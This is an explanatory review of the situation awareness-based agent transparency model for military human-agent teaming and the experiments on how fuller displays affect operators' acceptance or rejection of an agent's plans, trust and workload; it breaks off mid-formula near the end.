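# Agent transparency in military human-robot teaming: the three-level model and the experiments that tested it

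## The three-level model and how reliance on an agent is scored

Agent transparency is the quality of an interface that lets a person understand what an agent intends, how well it is performing, what it will do next and how it reached its plan. An agent is a robot or software system that perceives, plans, and acts or recommends with some independence from its operator, the person responsible for it. Military researchers took up the subject because armed forces want fewer people to run more unmanned vehicles, ideally with one operator supervising several at once. The operator then watches rather than steers, reads the agent's proposals and decides whether to accept them.

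In April 2014, a group at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida proposed a model of what an agent's operator should see, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). It sorts the information that an agent's interface can display into three levels: what the agent is doing and intends to do (Level 1), why (Level 2), and what it expects to happen (Level 3). Experimenters have since built displays from these levels and measured whether operators decide better when shown more of them.

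### The operator's problem

Suppose an operator is defending a base with aerial and ground vehicles. Something suspicious turns up, and a planning agent recommends which two vehicles to send and which route each should take. The agent is usually right but sometimes wrong, perhaps because a report reached the operator but not the agent, or because the agent is following a constraint that no longer matters. The operator has to accept the plan or override it, often while answering messages and watching for other threats.

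If this operator accepts every plan, they inherit every error the agent makes. Reworking every plan from scratch would avoid those errors but save no work. A good operator has to tell the right plans from the wrong ones case by case, and quickly. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which operators doubted their agents because they could not tell what state the agent was in or see the rationale for its behaviour.

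In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two kinds of error in relying on automation, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when it is wrong. It is associated with complacency, or too little checking, and produces errors of omission (the operator misses a problem because no alert sounded) and commission (the operator follows the automation despite contradictory evidence). Disuse is rejecting automation when it is right, most often after too many false alarms. The SAT model is a proposal about which information would reduce both.

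### Where the three levels come from

The model's three levels come from Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is going on in a changing environment. Endsley distinguished perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. For example, a military pilot perceives three enemy aircraft and their speed and position. The pilot comprehends something about their objective by seeing that they are flying close together in a particular place, and uses their pattern of behaviour to project how likely they are to attack.

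Chen and her colleagues applied this scheme to the agent alone instead of the whole environment. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, while the SAT levels describe what an interface displays, so Chen and colleagues define transparency as a "descriptive quality of an interface". *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, instead treats transparency as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. The difference matters for reading experiments because an experimenter can set the display but has to measure the awareness, and a fuller display may not produce it.

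A second source is the beliefs-desires-intentions framework, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff presented in 1995 to describe rational software agents. Beliefs are the information the agent has about the world, which it updates through sensors, messages and inference. Desires are the goals it could pursue, and intentions are the goals it has committed to achieving. Desires and intentions correspond fairly directly to Level 1 of the SAT model, and the beliefs that support them to Level 2.

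The third source is John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 argument that people base their trust in automation on its purpose, process and performance. Chen and colleagues illustrate these with an unmanned vehicle. Its purpose might be to detect threats along a route. Its process is what the algorithm does, for instance whether it only monitors an area or identifies threats within a certain distance. Its performance is its record and its limits. For example, it might be unreliable on some terrain but good at marking threats with a laser pointer. Lee later proposed that interfaces should show all three, along with their history, in a simplified form that does not overwhelm the operator.

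### One plan, level by level

Bhaskara reproduces wording from an experiment by Stowers and colleagues in which participants compared Plan A and Plan B for unmanned vehicles. One plan used Hawk, an unmanned aircraft, and Panther, a road vehicle, to search for a man.

At Level 1 the operator sees only the plan, meaning the vehicles, their task and their routes on the map. In a related experiment, the Level 1 line read "A1 sector search on friendly boat", without a reason. For the base-defence planner that the Army group was helping to design, Chen and colleagues also included in Level 1 the goal, each vehicle's role and health, and system status such as weather reports and alerts.

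Level 2 adds the agent's reasons. In Stowers's display these included "Hawk is the fastest UAV. Panther has pedestrian avoidance technology" and a note that both vehicles suit a search in poor visibility. Participants also saw how heavily the agent weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. Reasons can also be shown graphically. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell in which a larger icon means that a vehicle will arrive sooner and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle fits the mission. An operator can see at a glance, for example, that the agent passed over the nearest vehicle because it lacks the right equipment.

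Level 3 adds the agent's forecast that Hawk will arrive first and Panther will make good time on the base road, along with each plan's projected success on the same four criteria. The last layer states the agent's uncertainty ("It is uncertain how long the search will take") and its working assumption that the vehicles will find the man quickly.

If the operator learns from an outside source that a fallen tree has blocked the base road, then with Level 1 alone they must notice that Panther's route uses the road and work out what follows. The Level 3 forecast gives the road as the basis for Panther's speed, so the operator can easily see the weak point. If the operator learns instead that the man is hiding, the uncertainty line is the useful one, because it states the assumption that has just failed. The level that helps depends on where the agent's error lies, which is one reason to expect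 experiments with different tasks to give different results.

The 2014 version of the model included uncertainty about the agent's projections in Level 3. Some later experimenters, including Stowers, made uncertainty a separate layer, so their conditions are 1+2, 1+2+3 and 1+2+3+U. Others kept projection and uncertainty together under the label 1+2+3. That label can therefore refer to displays with different content in different studies.

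When Chen and colleagues reviewed the evidence on how to show uncertainty in 2014, they called it "anything but clear". People misread extreme probabilities, and the scale makes this worse. A move from 0.95 to 0.99 looks trivial, but the same move written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, is easy to recognise as a fivefold change. The report recommended using ranges or graphics instead of single numbers, training operators to read them, and presenting military outcomes as chances of success rather than failure. That last recommendation can itself push operators towards one plan because, by the report's own account, people lean towards the safe option when a choice is framed as a gain and gamble when it is framed as a loss.

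### Different aspects, not a ladder

Chen and colleagues describe Levels 1 to 3 as "simply different aspects" of transparency, and an interface may not need all of them. Their example is an operator short of time, who may be able to decide well enough from the proposed action (Level 1) and the projected outcome (Level 3) without the reasoning (Level 2). This differs explicitly from Endsley's theory, in which people must perceive and understand a situation before they can project it.

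If the levels are separate kinds of information, a designer can choose among them to suit the task, and transparency is not a single scale. Testing whether they are separate would take displays that show Level 3 without Level 2, or Level 2 without Level 3. The usual experiment instead adds each level to the ones before it, so the kind and amount of information change together.

The levels also overlap more than their numbering suggests. The 2014 lists of what to display put the agent's past performance under both Level 2, as part of the rationale, and Level 3, as a guide to its limits. Both placements make sense, since a poor record on muddy ground is a reason to avoid mud and also a forecast of trouble there. But two designers who follow the model could therefore build different "Level 2" screens.

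### Two-way transparency, and Lyons's alternative

The 2014 model covers only what the agent communicates to the operator. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) extended it to both directions in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. They saw agents turning from tools into teammates that could learn, balance priorities and replan during a mission, and they argued that teammates need to know about each other. In their example, an agent's plan respects three constraints, but the operator has seen an intelligence report and knows that the third no longer applies. A display of the agent's reasoning reveals the problem, but it only helps if the operator can tell the agent to drop the constraint.

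The extended version, the Dynamic SAT model, has two parts. One describes how the agent's goals and actions, its reasoning and its projections affect one another. Choosing a plan narrows the outcomes the agent has to project and determines which constraints matter, and a failed projection forces a new plan. For example, an autonomous vehicle must visit a tree and then a sign. It meets an obstruction on the way to the tree and uses that experience to choose a different route to the sign. When it gets stuck in a mud puddle, it is not where it projected it would be, so it switches to a new goal of getting out. By then, a display that was accurate when the vehicle set off is out of date at all three levels.

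The other part is bidirectional transparency, in which the human can question the agent's reasoning, correct its forecast or change the plan at any time, and the agent needs to know the human's intent, constraints and overall objective. Both also need a shared understanding of who is responsible for which task. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues hoped that this two-way exchange would also spare operators from too much information, because they could tell the agent what they need. That was a conjecture when they published it, and the three research programmes they reviewed had tested displays that conveyed information from the agent to the human. They also continued to call the three levels independent while describing them as interrelated. Both descriptions can be true if the levels are independent in what a screen can show and interrelated in how a plan is formed, but the paper does not make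 that distinction.

The main alternative came a year before the SAT model, from the US Air Force's research office. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, divided the matter by whom the information is about. Robot-to-human transparency covers what the robot conveys about itself and its world, in four models:

- The intentional model is the robot's purpose and its general way of dealing with people, including whether and when it might override a human order.
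- The task model is its current goal, its progress, its errors and its capabilities in the present context.
- The analytical model is the principles by which it reaches decisions.
- The environment model is its grasp of terrain, weather, hostility and time limits.

Robot-of-human transparency is what the robot conveys about its understanding of the person. It includes a teamwork model, which covers who does what and at what level of autonomy, and a human state model, which covers whether the operator is overloaded, frustrated or tired. So half of Lyons's 2013 scheme was already the two-way element that the Army group added in 2018.

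Much of the rest overlaps. The task model resembles Level 1 and the analytical model resembles Level 2. Lyons has no separate heading for projected outcomes, which have their own level in the SAT model. He does include something the SAT levels largely lack, an account of what the machine is for and how it will behave towards people, independent of its current plan. *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context* (Lyons and Havig, 2014) developed the account in terms of shared awareness and shared intent, and the Army group listed it among the SAT model's sources.

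Lyons also notes that training, as well as an interface, can make a robot transparent. Someone who has trained with a system may already know its purpose and how it analyses data, and so need less of this information on the screen. He advises caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, since people who understand a robot deeply could perceive it and rely on it differently. This caution applies to nearly all of the evidence.

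### What the model predicted

In 2014, Chen and colleagues predicted that workload would rise with transparency, because operators would have more on the screen to read and process. They also expected that designers could offset part of the increase by having the agent do calculations that operators would otherwise do mentally, such as the chance of success, and by combining several quantities into one graphic.

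Chen and colleagues' other prediction was that transparency would make trust better calibrated, not that it would raise trust. Trust should be high for a perfectly reliable agent, moderate for a somewhat unreliable one, and low for an unreliable one, so a good display of a bad agent should make people trust it less. Calibrated trust should then lead to better decisions about when to use the agent, and those decisions to better performance. Later writers often blur this prediction. Bhaskara, summarising the work three years later, says the model improves the operator's subjective trust as well as calibration, which is a stronger claim than the original.

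Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues reported that showing an agent's uncertainty can raise trust in a less reliable system, because the operator comes to trust the agent to identify its own limits. This need not contradict the 2014 prediction, since a person can have little confidence in a particular plan but a lot of confidence in the agent's warnings about it. A single trust score cannot separate these two attitudes, so a rise in the score cannot be judged a success or a failure without comparing it with what operators did.

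### Scoring what operators do

To score reliance, the 2014 report gives a matrix that crosses whether the agent's advice is right with how the operator responds. Its labels come from signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is that the agent's advice is right.

| Agent's advice | Operator's response | Name | Signal detection label | Trust it implies |
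|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Proper use | Hit | Calibrated |
| Right | Overrides | Disuse | Miss | Distrust |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | False alarm | Overtrust |
| Wrong | Overrides with a correct alternative | Correct rejection (the report's "proper disuse") | Correct rejection | Calibrated |
| Wrong | Overrides with another wrong choice | Erroneous override | Error | Error |

The fifth row covers an operator who correctly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with an equally bad one. This can't happen when the operator chooses between two plans and one is always correct, because rejecting the wrong plan means picking the right one. Experiments of that kind measure whether operators can spot bad advice, but not whether they can come up with something better.

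Chen and colleagues use "reliance" in an unusual sense, to mean how far the operator depends on the agent for information rather than consulting other sources. They call following the agent's suggestions "compliance." An operator who reads only the agent's reports but ignores its plans therefore has high reliance and low compliance. Below, "calibrated reliance" instead means a high rate of proper use together with a high rate of correct rejection.

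Why both rates are necessary is easiest to see in numbers. Take an agent that gives advice in eight cases and is right in five. An operator who accepts everything scores 5 out of 8, or 62.5%, without reading a word. Another accepts 90% of the right advice and rejects 70% of the wrong advice. On average that yields 4.5 correct decisions from the five good cases and 2.1 from the three bad ones, 6.6 out of 8, or 82.5%. In general, if *r* is the agent's reliability, *p* the rate of proper use and *c* the rate of correct rejection, then

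accuracy = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *c*

Suppose that adding a layer of explanation to a display raises proper use from 75% to 90% but lowers correct rejection from 60% to 35%. If the agent is right on five of every eight trials, overall accuracy is 69.4% both before the change, (3.75 + 1.8) / 8, and after it, (4.5 + 1.05) / 8.

| Operator | Proper use | Correct rejection | Accuracy | Sum of the two rates, less 100 |
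|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 62.5% | 0 |
| Well calibrated | 90% | 70% | 82.5% | 60 |
| Before the new display | 75% | 60% | 69.4% | 35 |
| After the new display | 90% | 35% | 69.4% | 25 |

The new display has made this operator more willing to accept both good and bad advice. Someone who accepts a fixed share of plans without looking at them will accept the same share of right plans as of wrong ones. The rates of accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones will then always add up to 100, and the last column will read zero. Anything above zero reflects an ability to tell good advice from bad, and this operator's ability has gone down. If the experimenter had reported only proper use, the result would have looked like evidence for transparency.

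Overall accuracy can be misleading too, especially when the agent is very reliable. If the agent is right nine times in ten, an operator who accepts everything scores 90%, while the well-calibrated operator in the table scores 88%. Accuracy also counts rejecting a good plan and carrying out a bad one as equal mistakes, though they are seldom equally serious in a convoy or a base under attack. An experiment that uses a very reliable agent therefore has to report separately how often operators reject wrong advice, and it needs enough cases of wrong advice to estimate that rate.

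### Measures and designs

Experimenters record operators' workload as well as their decisions. The standard measure of workload is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate the demands of a task they have just finished, such as mental effort and time pressure. Because it measures how hard the work felt, researchers often use it alongside response time, the interval between the appearance of the agent's advice and the operator's decision. An operator may take longer over a fuller display without feeling more burdened.

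Many studies measure situation awareness with SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter interrupts the task, asks participants what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and checks their answers against the simulation. Questions about the agent can follow the three SAT levels, so researchers can test whether, for example, displaying the agent's reasoning improves people's understanding of that reasoning in particular.

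Trust scales are questionnaires that ask people how much they trust the agent, sometimes separately for its ability to gather information, analyse it and recommend decisions. They measure attitude, whereas proper use and correct rejection measure behaviour. The 2014 prediction was about matching trust to reliability, so a trust score can count for or against the model only when it is compared with the agent's actual reliability.

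Some experiments use a within-subjects design, in which every participant works with every display. Each person serves as his or her own comparison, so a fairly small sample can reveal a modest effect. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) used this design with three levels of transparency. Its weakness is carry-over. People improve with practice and may remember what a fuller display taught them, so experimenters vary the order of the displays across participants. Other experiments use a between-subjects design, in which each group works with only one display. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) used this design with three groups. It avoids carry-over, but differences between the people in the groups add noise, so the study needs more participants to detect the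 same effect.

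## Experiments in which an operator chooses between an agent's plans

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory tested whether a fuller display helps an operator tell good advice from bad. They offered operators two plans, one of which was right, and counted how often the operators chose it. The experiments were part of IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), a project funded by the US Department of Defense. "UxV" covers unmanned vehicles that fly, drive or float.

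IMPACT's designers wanted one person to be able to run a mixed group of such vehicles by calling plays, as a football coach does. A play is a template, such as a route reconnaissance with set numbers of aircraft and ground vehicles. The project also aimed to build an agent that could recommend a play to the operator. In the full design, one software agent chooses the vehicles and sensors, another plans the routes, and a third monitors for departures from the plan. The operator sets the mission and must approve the plan before any vehicle moves.

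The transparency experiments used a much simpler set-up. As Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues explain in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the participants were college students and the agent was a simulation that the researchers could quickly reconfigure to show more or less information. Each student chose between plans that the agent proposed.

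### The task

Each student played an operator in charge of six vehicles: two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. Before each mission, the student monitored the vehicles' locations and condition. The student also received four messages, which could be patrol reports, vehicle updates or word from the commander. Two of the four were relevant to the coming decision.

The student then received a mission, such as responding to an unknown craft near the shoreline beside a naval base. The agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a fallback. The two plans used different vehicles, routes and sensors. The student had to compare them on speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities, check them against what the commander wanted, and pick one.

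The agent recommended the wrong plan in three of every eight missions because it lacked a piece of intelligence or an update to the commander's intent that the student had received. For example, if the commander now wants wide coverage rather than a quick arrival, the student can easily spot the mismatch when the display lists speed as the agent's main reason.

Mercado and colleagues reported the earlier of the two main experiments in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, 24 in all, and received nine wrong recommendations. The experimenters counterbalanced the scenarios across the displays so that easier missions would not favor any one display.

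### Three displays

The plainest display showed the plan on the map and a short description of it, without reasons (Level 1).

The next display added the agent's reasoning (Level 2). A text box listed the factors behind the recommendation, such as the environment, the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and how well each vehicle suited the job. A graphic like a pie chart, which the researchers called a sprocket, showed each factor as a wedge that varied in size and colour.

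The fullest display added uncertainty. A wedge of the sprocket and a vehicle's icon on the map turned transparent, and a bullet point stated the uncertainty, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues label this condition 1+2+3 and describe the addition as projection, including uncertainty. Bhaskara, who describes the display element by element, reports only uncertainty as the addition. The operators do not seem to have received the kind of forecast that the SAT model puts at Level 3, such as which vehicle would arrive first or how likely each plan was to succeed. The gains from the fullest display are therefore best read as evidence about showing uncertainty, and they provide little evidence about the value of projected outcomes.

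### Accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones

Operators who saw the agent's reasons accepted 87% of its right recommendations, 11 points more than with the plan alone, according to Bhaskara. Also showing its uncertainty raised this to 89%, but only the first increase was statistically significant. Reasons raised the share of wrong recommendations that operators rejected by 12 points to 67%, and uncertainty raised it by another 14 points to 81%. Both of these increases were significant.

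The rates for the plan-only display can be calculated by working back from these figures. Because the agent was right in five of every eight missions, overall accuracy can also be calculated from the rates, using the formula in the previous section.

| Display | Proper use | Correct rejection | Accuracy | Sum of the two rates, less 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything, for comparison | 100% | 0% | 62.5% | 0 |
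| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68.1% | 31 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 79.5% | 54 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86.0% | 70 |

When the agent showed its plan without reasons, operators did only slightly better than someone who accepted every recommendation unread. They accepted 45% of the wrong plans, even though they had the messages they needed to catch the agent's mistakes. When the agent also gave its reasons, operators accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more willing to agree.

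Adding uncertainty information helped almost entirely by leading operators to reject more of the agent's wrong plans. Bhaskara interprets this as a sign that the information encouraged operators to question the agent and overrule it when it was wrong. It does not seem to have made them doubt everything, because proper use, meaning acceptance of the agent's right plans, rose slightly. The experiment did not show whether the uncertainty information directed operators to the particular weak point in a plan or made them read the whole display more carefully.

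The gains look smaller when counted in missions. Each operator saw three wrong recommendations per display, so an individual's correct-rejection score could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. On average, operators rejected 1.65 of the three when shown only the plan, 2.01 when also shown the reasons, and 2.43 when shown uncertainty as well. Over eight missions, the difference between the plainest and fullest displays was about four-fifths of an additional bad plan rejected and two-thirds of an additional good plan accepted per person. That is a worthwhile improvement, but even with the fullest display operators sent out vehicles on nearly one in five of the wrong plans.

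### Trust, usability and effort

Mercado and colleagues also measured participants' trust in the agent, using a 16-item questionnaire adapted from an established scale for trust in automation. Participants rated the system separately for gathering information, analysing it, suggesting decisions and carrying out actions. The experimenters used only the ratings for analysing information and suggesting decisions, because the agent just displayed information and proposed decisions.

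Trust in the agent's analysis was the same whatever the display. According to Bhaskara, Mercado and colleagues had expected this because the information behind the recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Trust in the agent's suggestions was higher with the fullest display than with the plan alone. Trust with the display that gave reasons fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. In the closing summary, Bhaskara reports that adding uncertainty information raised trust significantly over reasons alone, which does not match the more detailed account earlier in the same review.

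Participants accepted more right plans and rejected more wrong ones, which is better evidence of calibration than their trust scores. The experimenters analysed trust after the first block of missions, when each person had used only one display, so the trust comparison is between different groups of people, while the accuracy comparison is within the same people. It is also unclear whether the increase in trust was desirable, since the agent was right five times in eight with every display.

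Participants also rated the system's usability on a ten-statement scale with items such as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently". Both fuller displays scored higher than the plan-only display and did not differ from each other.

Response time, measured from the arrival of the plans to the choice, and NASA-TLX scores did not differ between displays. Mercado and colleagues reported that their objective measures of workload did not rise either. The SAT model's authors had predicted in 2014 that workload would rise. In the same year, Helldin and colleagues had found that showing the accuracy and uncertainty of an automated target classifier improved trust and performance, but made people slower and increased their workload. Mercado and colleagues concluded that transparency could bring its benefits "without additional costs".

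### Separating projection from uncertainty

The second main experiment checked this conclusion and also split up the fullest display. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) redesigned the interface and tested it before the experiment with a focus group and flash tests, which show people a screen briefly and ask what they took in. They moved most of the explanatory information off the map and into a separate area below it, as text and a sliding bar scale. The task stayed the same, and the agent's recommendations were still right five times out of eight.

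The students in this experiment used three displays. The first showed the plan and reasons (1+2), the second added projected outcomes (1+2+3), and the third added uncertainty as well (1+2+3+U). The Hawk and Panther forecasts in the previous section come from this experiment, so the students saw the kind of projected outcomes that Mercado's displays seem to have lacked.

Operators chose better with either of the fuller displays than with 1+2. Proper use and correct rejection, scored separately, were both highest with 1+2+3+U and significantly higher than with 1+2.

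That last comparison adds two layers at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the forecasts and how much from the uncertainty information. The experiment also had no Level 1 baseline, so it shows what forecasts and uncertainty information add for an operator who already has the agent's reasons, but not what the reasons themselves contribute. Combining these results with Mercado's into one rising line from Level 1 to full transparency would be a mistake, because the two experiments used different interfaces as well as different conditions.

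Reported workload again did not differ significantly between displays. Responses took longer with the fuller displays, and the difference between 1+2 and 1+2+3+U was significant. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues attributed this to reading time, which seems right for a layout that relied heavily on text. Mercado's participants also had extra text to read but did not slow down. This may be because more of their information was on the map and in the sprocket, and uncertainty was shown by fading as well as words. The experimenters did not analyse the text and graphics separately in either study, so this is a guess.

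A short delay hardly matters when a boat needs many minutes to reach a suspicious vessel, but it might matter a great deal against an incoming drone. Workload scores did not change, but the extra reading may still have taken effort, and this uncertainty is a problem for the pooled analyses.

Stowers and colleagues found that usability appeared to fall when the interface displayed uncertainty, even though operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface. Participants rated 1+2+3 the most usable display and 1+2+3+U the least, so a designer who relied on the ratings would have left out the uncertainty information with which operators made their best decisions.

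Participants trusted the agent's analysis of information most when they saw its uncertainty, but they trusted its suggested decisions most with the 1+2+3 display, which left uncertainty out. This is what one would expect if people took the uncertainty seriously, crediting the agent with a careful analysis but becoming a little more cautious about the resulting plan. In Mercado's experiment the fullest display raised trust in suggestions and left trust in analysis unchanged, so the pattern is not stable. The two experiments also measured trust differently, as Stowers and colleagues followed it over the whole session and adjusted for participants' existing attitudes towards automation. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, summarised two experiments with displays built on the SAT model and concluded that trust increased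 with transparency "only to a degree", with no further increase once the displays included uncertainty.

The journal version, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), came four years later and reports the same overall pattern: better decisions and better calibrated trust with the more transparent displays, no significant rise in reported workload, and longer response times. It describes the delay as a small loss of efficiency. But its abstract lists the conditions differently, as basic information, then basic information with reasoning, then both with uncertainty. Those conditions would include a Level 1 baseline but no separate test of projection, much like Mercado's design. Bhaskara gives the conditions as 1+2, 1+2+3 and 1+2+3+U, as do Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, and Bhaskara also quotes the projection statement from the screen.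 This report uses their more detailed account. Someone who read only the 2020 abstract would think the experiment showed the value of reasoning, which it was not set up to test.

### An agent that criticises

The agent's wording was neutral in both experiments. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming*, Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2017) gave the agent's messages a critical framing in some conditions and tested two levels of transparency, one higher and one lower.

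Participants viewed the critical agent more favourably and trusted it more at both levels of transparency, and the effect was stronger when the agent was less transparent.

So an agent can gain trust through its tone, apart from how much it explains. Tone mattered most to people who had little other information. Showing operators the agent's reasons gives them a better basis than tone for judging it, a benefit of transparency that the accuracy figures do not capture.

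### How far the results reach

The evidence that transparency helped people make better choices in this task is fairly good. Two experiments with different interfaces found effects in the same direction, and each participant served as their own comparison. The experimenters also measured both acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice, which many studies of trust in automation do not. It is less clear which other tasks the result applies to.

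The agent's only mistakes came from reasoning soundly with out-of-date information. The operator had the missing fact, which had arrived in one of four messages shortly before the decision. To catch the error, the operator had to match a message to a reason on the same screen, and the displays made that easier. The situation is realistic, since headquarters often has information that a planning system lacks. But an agent can also go wrong because a sensor misreads a road or because its model of a vehicle is faulty. The reasons on its display would then be wrong too, and no message would arrive to contradict them. In Mercado's experiment the supporting information was always accurate, so operators never faced a persuasive explanation of a bad plan. A display that helps people spot outdated information might also make them more likely to accept false information.

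Operators in the two-plan experiments also never had to come up with a better plan themselves, whereas real operators may face two poor plans or need to repair one that is nearly right. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues point out that the IMPACT interfaces for trained military personnel allow for this by letting the operator change the agent's constraints and ask for more of its rationale. In the experiments, a student who knew that the commander's priorities had changed could not tell the agent. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggested adding a chat box, but noted that it would require either extensive operator training or an agent that could understand ordinary language well.

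The agent was wrong in three cases out of eight, and this rate never varied. Errors that frequent give people good reason to check the agent, and they meet their first bad recommendation early. Nobody would field a planner that unreliable. Checking is better than accepting every plan only when the operator catches more wrong plans than he or she turns down right ones, which depends on how often the agent is wrong. At the acceptance and rejection rates from Mercado's fullest display, checking is better as long as the agent's reliability is below about 88%. The threshold is about 84% when the display gives reasons but no uncertainty, and about 70% when it shows the plan alone.

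Operators would not keep the same rates with a more reliable agent. People tend to accept more plans from an agent that is nearly always right, including the rare bad plan, which may be the one that kills people. The most important question for a real system is whether reasons and uncertainty would still get operators to examine that plan. We can't answer this from experiments with a fixed rate of three errors in eight, or learn from them whether trust changes with reliability.

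The results may not apply to trained operators on long missions, because the participants were students and the missions were short. A display that says one aircraft is faster than another is bound to help students, who need to learn this, but a trained operator may already know it and be slowed down by reading it. Experience might also make the uncertainty layer more useful, because someone who knows the vehicles can judge whether fog is a serious problem for them. The students completed eight separate missions with each display, so they did not have to deal with the results of earlier choices or stay alert through hours in which nothing went wrong.

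The SAT model's argument depends on a fuller display giving operators better awareness of the agent, but neither main experiment tested this. Bhaskara points out that the experimenters measured decisions and trust but not operators' situation awareness or their mental model of the agent. The improvement fits the theory, but it would also fit a simpler account in which people use the list of reasons as a checklist to compare with their messages, without understanding the agent any better. The two accounts make different predictions for a new situation, where a checklist drawn up for the old one would be of little use.

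Bhaskara wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet established whether time pressure or a second task would eliminate the benefit of transparency. Researchers outside the US Army have since used similar two-plan tasks, varying the time allowed, the risk and the agent's reliability.

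## Experiments on transparent advice under risk, time pressure and changing reliability

Researchers at the University of Western Australia, working with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, built a two-plan task like the American one, except that the agent's explanation was wrong whenever its advice was. They varied the agent's reliability, the time allowed and the consequences of a mistake. More detailed displays usually made people quicker and more likely to accept correct advice, but rarely made them better at rejecting wrong advice.

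### A task in which the explanation can be wrong

For each mission, an agent called the Recommender proposes one unmanned vehicle as Plan A and offers another as Plan B. The participant picks one and then learns which was right. Each vehicle has scores for time to destination, fuel consumption and discoverability (how easily others can detect it), and lower is better on all three. Percentages on the screen show how much each score counts. With weights of 80, 10 and 10, only the first score matters, but with 40, 40 and 20 the participant has to balance the first two.

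Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain. Only symbols on a vehicle's route affect its scores, and each raises or lowers one score by a stated number. A careful participant can therefore work out the right vehicle unaided, and participants practiced this on 20 training missions.

The agent makes mistakes by overlooking a relevant symbol or by getting its effect wrong. Suppose time has a weight of 80%. Vehicle 1 needs 32 minutes, and Vehicle 2 needs 20 plus 14 for a thunderstorm on its route, so Vehicle 1 is the right choice. If the agent adds only 10 minutes for the storm, it estimates 30 minutes for Vehicle 2 and recommends it.

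The simplest display, which the researchers treat as roughly Level 1, uses row height in a table to show how much weight the agent gave each score. The middle display (1+2) adds a bar for each vehicle's final score and marks the vehicle the agent rates as better. In the example, it would show 30 minutes for Vehicle 2 and mark that vehicle as better. The fullest display (1+2+3) also shows which symbols the agent took into account and how much it added or subtracted for each. The participant can then catch the error by comparing the 10 on the graph with the 14 on the map, instead of redoing the sum. Until they do, they see a bad plan with the wrong bar outlined in green.

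Some of the right plans also contained an error too small to change the choice of vehicle. This kept people from rejecting a plan as soon as they spotted any mistake.

Four papers using this task give detailed results, and each varied a different factor. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared a less reliable agent with a more reliable one. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested an agent that stated its confidence to some participants. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) sometimes withheld the recommendation and showed only the information behind it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested letting participants choose their own display in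 some missions. The table gives the change in results from the plainer display to the fuller one.

| Experiment | Participants | Agent's reliability | Displays | Proper use | Correct rejection | Time for correct decisions | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 193 | 65% or 90% | 1+2 against 1+2+3 | 88% to 94% | No reliable change | 18.0 to 13.5 s | 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100 |
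| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | 131 | 75% | 1 against 1+2+3 | 86% to 91% | 72% to 73% | 11.7 to 10.7 s | 4.5 to 4.2 out of 10 |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 73 | 80% | 1 against 1+2+3 | 88% to 92% | No reliable change | No reliable change | Not compared |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 88 | 80% | 1 against 1+2+3 | Higher | No reliable change | Faster | No reliable change |
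| Gegoff and colleagues, 2025 | 142 | 82.5% | Level 2 against Level 3 | Overall accuracy unchanged | Overall accuracy unchanged | 19.9 to 15.7 s | 59.3 to 52.9 out of 100 |

Almost all the participants were students. One summary table in the 2024 paper lists the lower proper-use figure for the fuller display, but the paper's breakdown by group and statistical tests both show higher proper use with that display. The 2023 experiment used a stricter definition of proper use than the others, under which a participant had to accept the right plan and also report correctly whether the agent's information was accurate.

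### Better judgement or more agreement

These researchers report two quantities from signal detection theory that separate an operator's ability to tell good advice from bad from a general willingness to agree. Let *p* be the rate of proper use and *m* the rate of misuse. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

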